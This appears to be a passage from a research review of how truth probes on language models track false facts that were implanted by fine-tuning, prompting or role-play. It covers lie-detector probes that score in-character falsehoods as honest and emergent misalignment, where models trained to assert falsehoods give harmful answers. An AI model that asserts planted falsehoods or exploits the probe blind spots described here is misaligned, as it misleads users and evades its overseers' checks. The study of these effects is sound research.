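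They used the Jacobian lens, a refinement of vocabulary projection that translates middle-layer activations into words. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared as the model processed an answer based on the fact. When the slot contained a false fact, these words appeared strongly in the original model, but in the trained model they appeared about as weakly as they did with true facts.

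The original model's result differs from what Slocum and colleagues found with the standard truth probe, which scored most prompted falsehoods as true. The two studies used different models and prompts. Slocum and colleagues used the most convincing of 20 prompts, while Sutradhar and Roger only stated the fact. The methods may also detect different things, since a model could represent a statement as true within the conversation and still carry signs that it is false in general.

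The lens results and the behaviour didn't fully match in the trained model either. Its activations showed little sign of disbelief, but when a user pushed back twice, it gave up the false fact more often than models trained separately on each fact did. Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for relying on the fact without mentioning the prompt. Its scores improved, including on kinds of question the rewards hadn't covered. They warn that the training directly optimised their main measure of belief, and may have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt without strengthening its belief in the fact.

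### Falsehoods stated in character

Role-play is a milder version of the same problem, since the model takes on a character's whole set of false beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues wrote two kinds of false statement for each of 15 historical characters. The character would have accepted the first kind, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and rejected the second, which covered similar topics. Both kinds are false, so the comparison varies only whether the character would agree.

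They report differences between scores because chat formatting shifts the scores. At layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B, their probe still mostly ranked true statements above false ones in chat format, with an AUC of 0.92. Between layers 24 and 30, its ranking was no better than chance, so correcting for an offset would not have helped.

Their main difference compares how the two kinds of falsehood changed when the model took on a character:

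protection gap = (change for accepted falsehoods) − (change for rejected falsehoods)

The gap was 0.86 with a detailed system prompt and 0.93 after fine-tuning on answers in character, and it was positive for all 15 characters with both methods. A positive gap doesn't show that the accepted falsehoods now looked true, because the gap would be +1 if their scores fell by 1 and those of the rejected falsehoods fell by 2. Sturgeon and colleagues themselves describe the accepted falsehoods as "suppressed less". On a scale where known falsehoods average 0 and known truths 1, accepted falsehoods averaged 0.43 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.86 for truths that the character would also have accepted.

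They compared this fine-tuning with two stronger interventions. In the first, Open Character Training, researchers write a short constitution for a character and train the model to follow it and to describe itself in that role. The second, training on bad medical advice, produces emergent misalignment, a side effect in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model misbehave much more widely.

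| Intervention on Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score | Stands by the falsehood when challenged | Reasons from the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Probe scores and behaviour agree for ordinary fine-tuning but not for character training or emergent misalignment. Character training made the model defend falsehoods slightly more often than emergent misalignment did, but raised the probe score less than half as much. The comparison is rough because the misaligned model was tested on different falsehoods. Its probe figure comes from statements denying or praising historical atrocities, while its behavioural figures cover a wider set.

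A statement's probe score weakly predicts whether the model will defend that statement. For the fine-tuned characters, the model defended about 7% of statements whose probe score was one standard deviation below average and about 27% of those one standard deviation above. The average correlation within a character was 0.21, so the probe score accounts for only about 4% of the variation in whether the model defended a statement.

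Sturgeon and colleagues placed each statement in the user's part of the conversation, so their test doesn't show whether the model would have said it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models write their own false answers as characters such as a flat-earther and a Ptolemaic astronomer. They kept only questions that the same models answered correctly as ordinary assistants, and tested eight existing probes and a new one. These are the AUCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

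| Probe | True answers from the assistant, false ones from the character | Both answers placed after the character's prompt | Wrong answer follows an instruction, right answer breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on plain true and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Trained on the same statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Reads the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
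| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

In the first test, a probe could do well just by detecting which prompt the model had received. When both cases used the character's prompt, the probe that reads the reply to "Did you lie?" fell well below chance. The test in the last column suggests one reason. The model had to work out 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and most probes gave a higher score to "[11]", which is wrong but follows the formatting instruction, than to "(13)", which is right but doesn't. An answer in character also follows an instruction, so such probes may score it as honest for that reason alone.

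The new probe's training data included prompts that required a wrong answer, which removed the link between answering correctly and following instructions. This probably explains most of the probe's success on the last test. Its success with the characters is more informative because it wasn't trained on them. It picked out the true answers even when the models answered in character, so the models evidently kept some information about their normal answers.

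Sturgeon and colleagues also trained on plain statements, but their check in chat format gave an AUC of 0.92 at the layer they used. The choice of layer may explain much of the difference from the low AUCs in the first row, so those low AUCs don't necessarily cast doubt on the study.

### Spread to related beliefs

A model that really represents a false fact as true should also represent related facts differently. A small study tested this by training Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on documents that gave wrong instructions for baking cakes, or claimed that astronomers found a new dwarf planet in 2024 or that the results of arithmetic depend on location. For each false fact, a difference-of-means probe scored 20 statements that the fact would make more likely and 20 negations of such statements. For example, if the dwarf planet existed, schools would be more likely to have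 updated their science lessons.

| Implanted fact | Model | Score of the fact, before → after | Change in related statements | Change in their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking advice | 3B | 0.27 → 0.80 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Baking advice | 8B | 0.09 → 0.47 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 → 0.99 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | 0.85 → 0.94 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Local arithmetic | 3B | 0.68 → 0.89 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
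| Local arithmetic | 8B | 0.40 → 0.94 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

The score of the implanted fact rose every time, but only the arithmetic fact clearly spread to related statements in both models. In the 8B model, the score of the baking advice rose by 0.38 while the scores of related statements barely moved, which looks more like learning a sentence than changing how the model represents baking. Final scores can mislead when the score before training was already high. The 3B model scored the false statement about the dwarf planet at 0.94 before training, so the 0.99 afterwards is almost no evidence of whether the training worked.

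Statements that started with extreme scores moved the most, usually towards the middle. The study took this to mean that confident beliefs aren't stable. Noise could explain part of the movement, because an unusually high or low first score tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. But unrelated statements showed no such trend, so noise is unlikely to explain all of it.

Implanting false facts can also make a model separate true statements from false ones less clearly in general. In the 8B model, the average gap between plainly true and plainly false statements was 0.88 before training. It fell to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on the false facts, and stayed at 0.88 or 0.89 after training on ordinary dialogue. But training on mathematics problems lowered it to 0.75, so training on different subject matter can have the same effect as training on falsehoods.

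Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found a stronger version of this effect in Qwen3 14B after training it on synthetic documents meant to give it unusual habits. The documents had nothing to do with Harry Potter, but the model's probability that he is real rose from 1% to 55%. The average gap between real and made-up things on truth probes shrank from 30 percentage points to 10.

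The damage showed up in both the model's answers and the probes. When the researchers asked whether things were real, the model's answers treated made-up ones as much more credible than before. On the probes, made-up things gained only about 5 points, while real ones lost about 16. A researcher who looked only at the probes might conclude that the model had become more sceptical, and one who looked only at the answers might conclude the opposite.

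Slocum and colleagues put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document, which Nutter and colleagues found largely prevents this damage. Without such precautions, a higher score for an implanted fact may only reflect a general loss of contrast between true and false statements. Scoring unrelated falsehoods before and after training would show whether this had happened.

### Facts that a model states while a probe rejects them

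The studies so far mostly compare methods that produce different answers. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, compared models that all gave the false answer. They chose 12 facts that Qwen3.6 27B already had right, such as Britain's vote to leave the European Union, and trained it to assert the opposite. Then they measured how far the truth still outscored the falsehood on a truth probe:

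surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / spread of scores on unrelated prompts

Suppose the true statements about the vote averaged 1.5, the false ones averaged 0.5, and the scores on unrelated prompts had a standard deviation of 2. The surviving belief would be (1.5 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.5. A value below zero would mean that the false statements now scored higher on average than the true ones.

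The researchers generated the training answers with two kinds of prompt. One told the model to answer incorrectly on the topic and never admit it. The other described a world in which Britain had stayed, and told the model that it knew this to be true. The researchers removed these prompts before training, so the model saw only questions and answers. Most models trained on answers from the described world had a surviving belief below zero, while those trained on deliberately incorrect answers more often still favored the truth.

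Unexpectedly, the more a model's probe scores still favoured the truth over the falsehood, the more often the model gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Across the facts taught through instructed answers, excluding an outlier about Pluto, the correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions. Every model stated the false fact, so the probe picked up a difference that matters for behaviour and that direct questions about the fact would have missed. But this rests on about a dozen facts, and something else about the facts whose true versions the models retained best may have caused the harmful answers.

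Another experiment in the same study complicates this interpretation. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on increasingly wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The models wrote answers about as wrong as those in training, but in multiple-choice questions they still gave the true answer a higher probability than the wrong one. As the training answers got more absurd, the truth probe became worse at telling true answers from the kind of wrong answer used in training. Depending on the measure, a researcher could conclude that a model believed the falsehood, rejected it or was undecided.

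In this experiment, the probe separated truth from falsehood least in the most misaligned models, whereas with the 12 facts it separated them most in the most misaligned models. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues explain both results by a conflict between what a model states and what it represents. They may be right, but the conflict appeared in the probe results for the single facts and in the multiple-choice probabilities for the broader topics, so neither measure can serve as a proxy for belief in both experiments.

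### Where probes and behaviour agree

Setting the facts side by side shows that the answer depends on which behaviour a researcher compares with the probe.

| Implanted fact | Direct answers | Under challenge | Truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the cutoff, trained in with documents | False version | Mostly keeps it | True on the standard and the stricter probe |
| Earlier plausible events, such as the Kansas vote, trained in | False version | Mostly keeps it | Mostly true on the standard probe; three of five pass the stricter one |
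| The same events, prompted | False version | Often drops them | Mostly true on the standard probe; fail the stricter one |
| Gravity weakening with the cube of distance, trained in | False version | Can identify it as false | Egregious facts often fail the standard probe and fail the stricter one |
| The aether, stated as Darwin after fine-tuning | False version | Usually drops such claims | Such claims score below the midpoint |

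Direct answers are the same in every row, so they can't show whether a model believes a falsehood or only repeats it. Answers under challenge agree more closely with the probes, especially the stricter one. The standard probe is unreliable on prompted events, which it scores much like trained ones even though models defend them far less when challenged.

The table also makes the agreement look closer than it is for any one fact. Slocum and colleagues report most of their results by grade, and they ran the stricter probe on a smaller model than the one they challenged. So their results don't show whether the two earlier events the stricter probe detected were also the ones a model gave up most easily.
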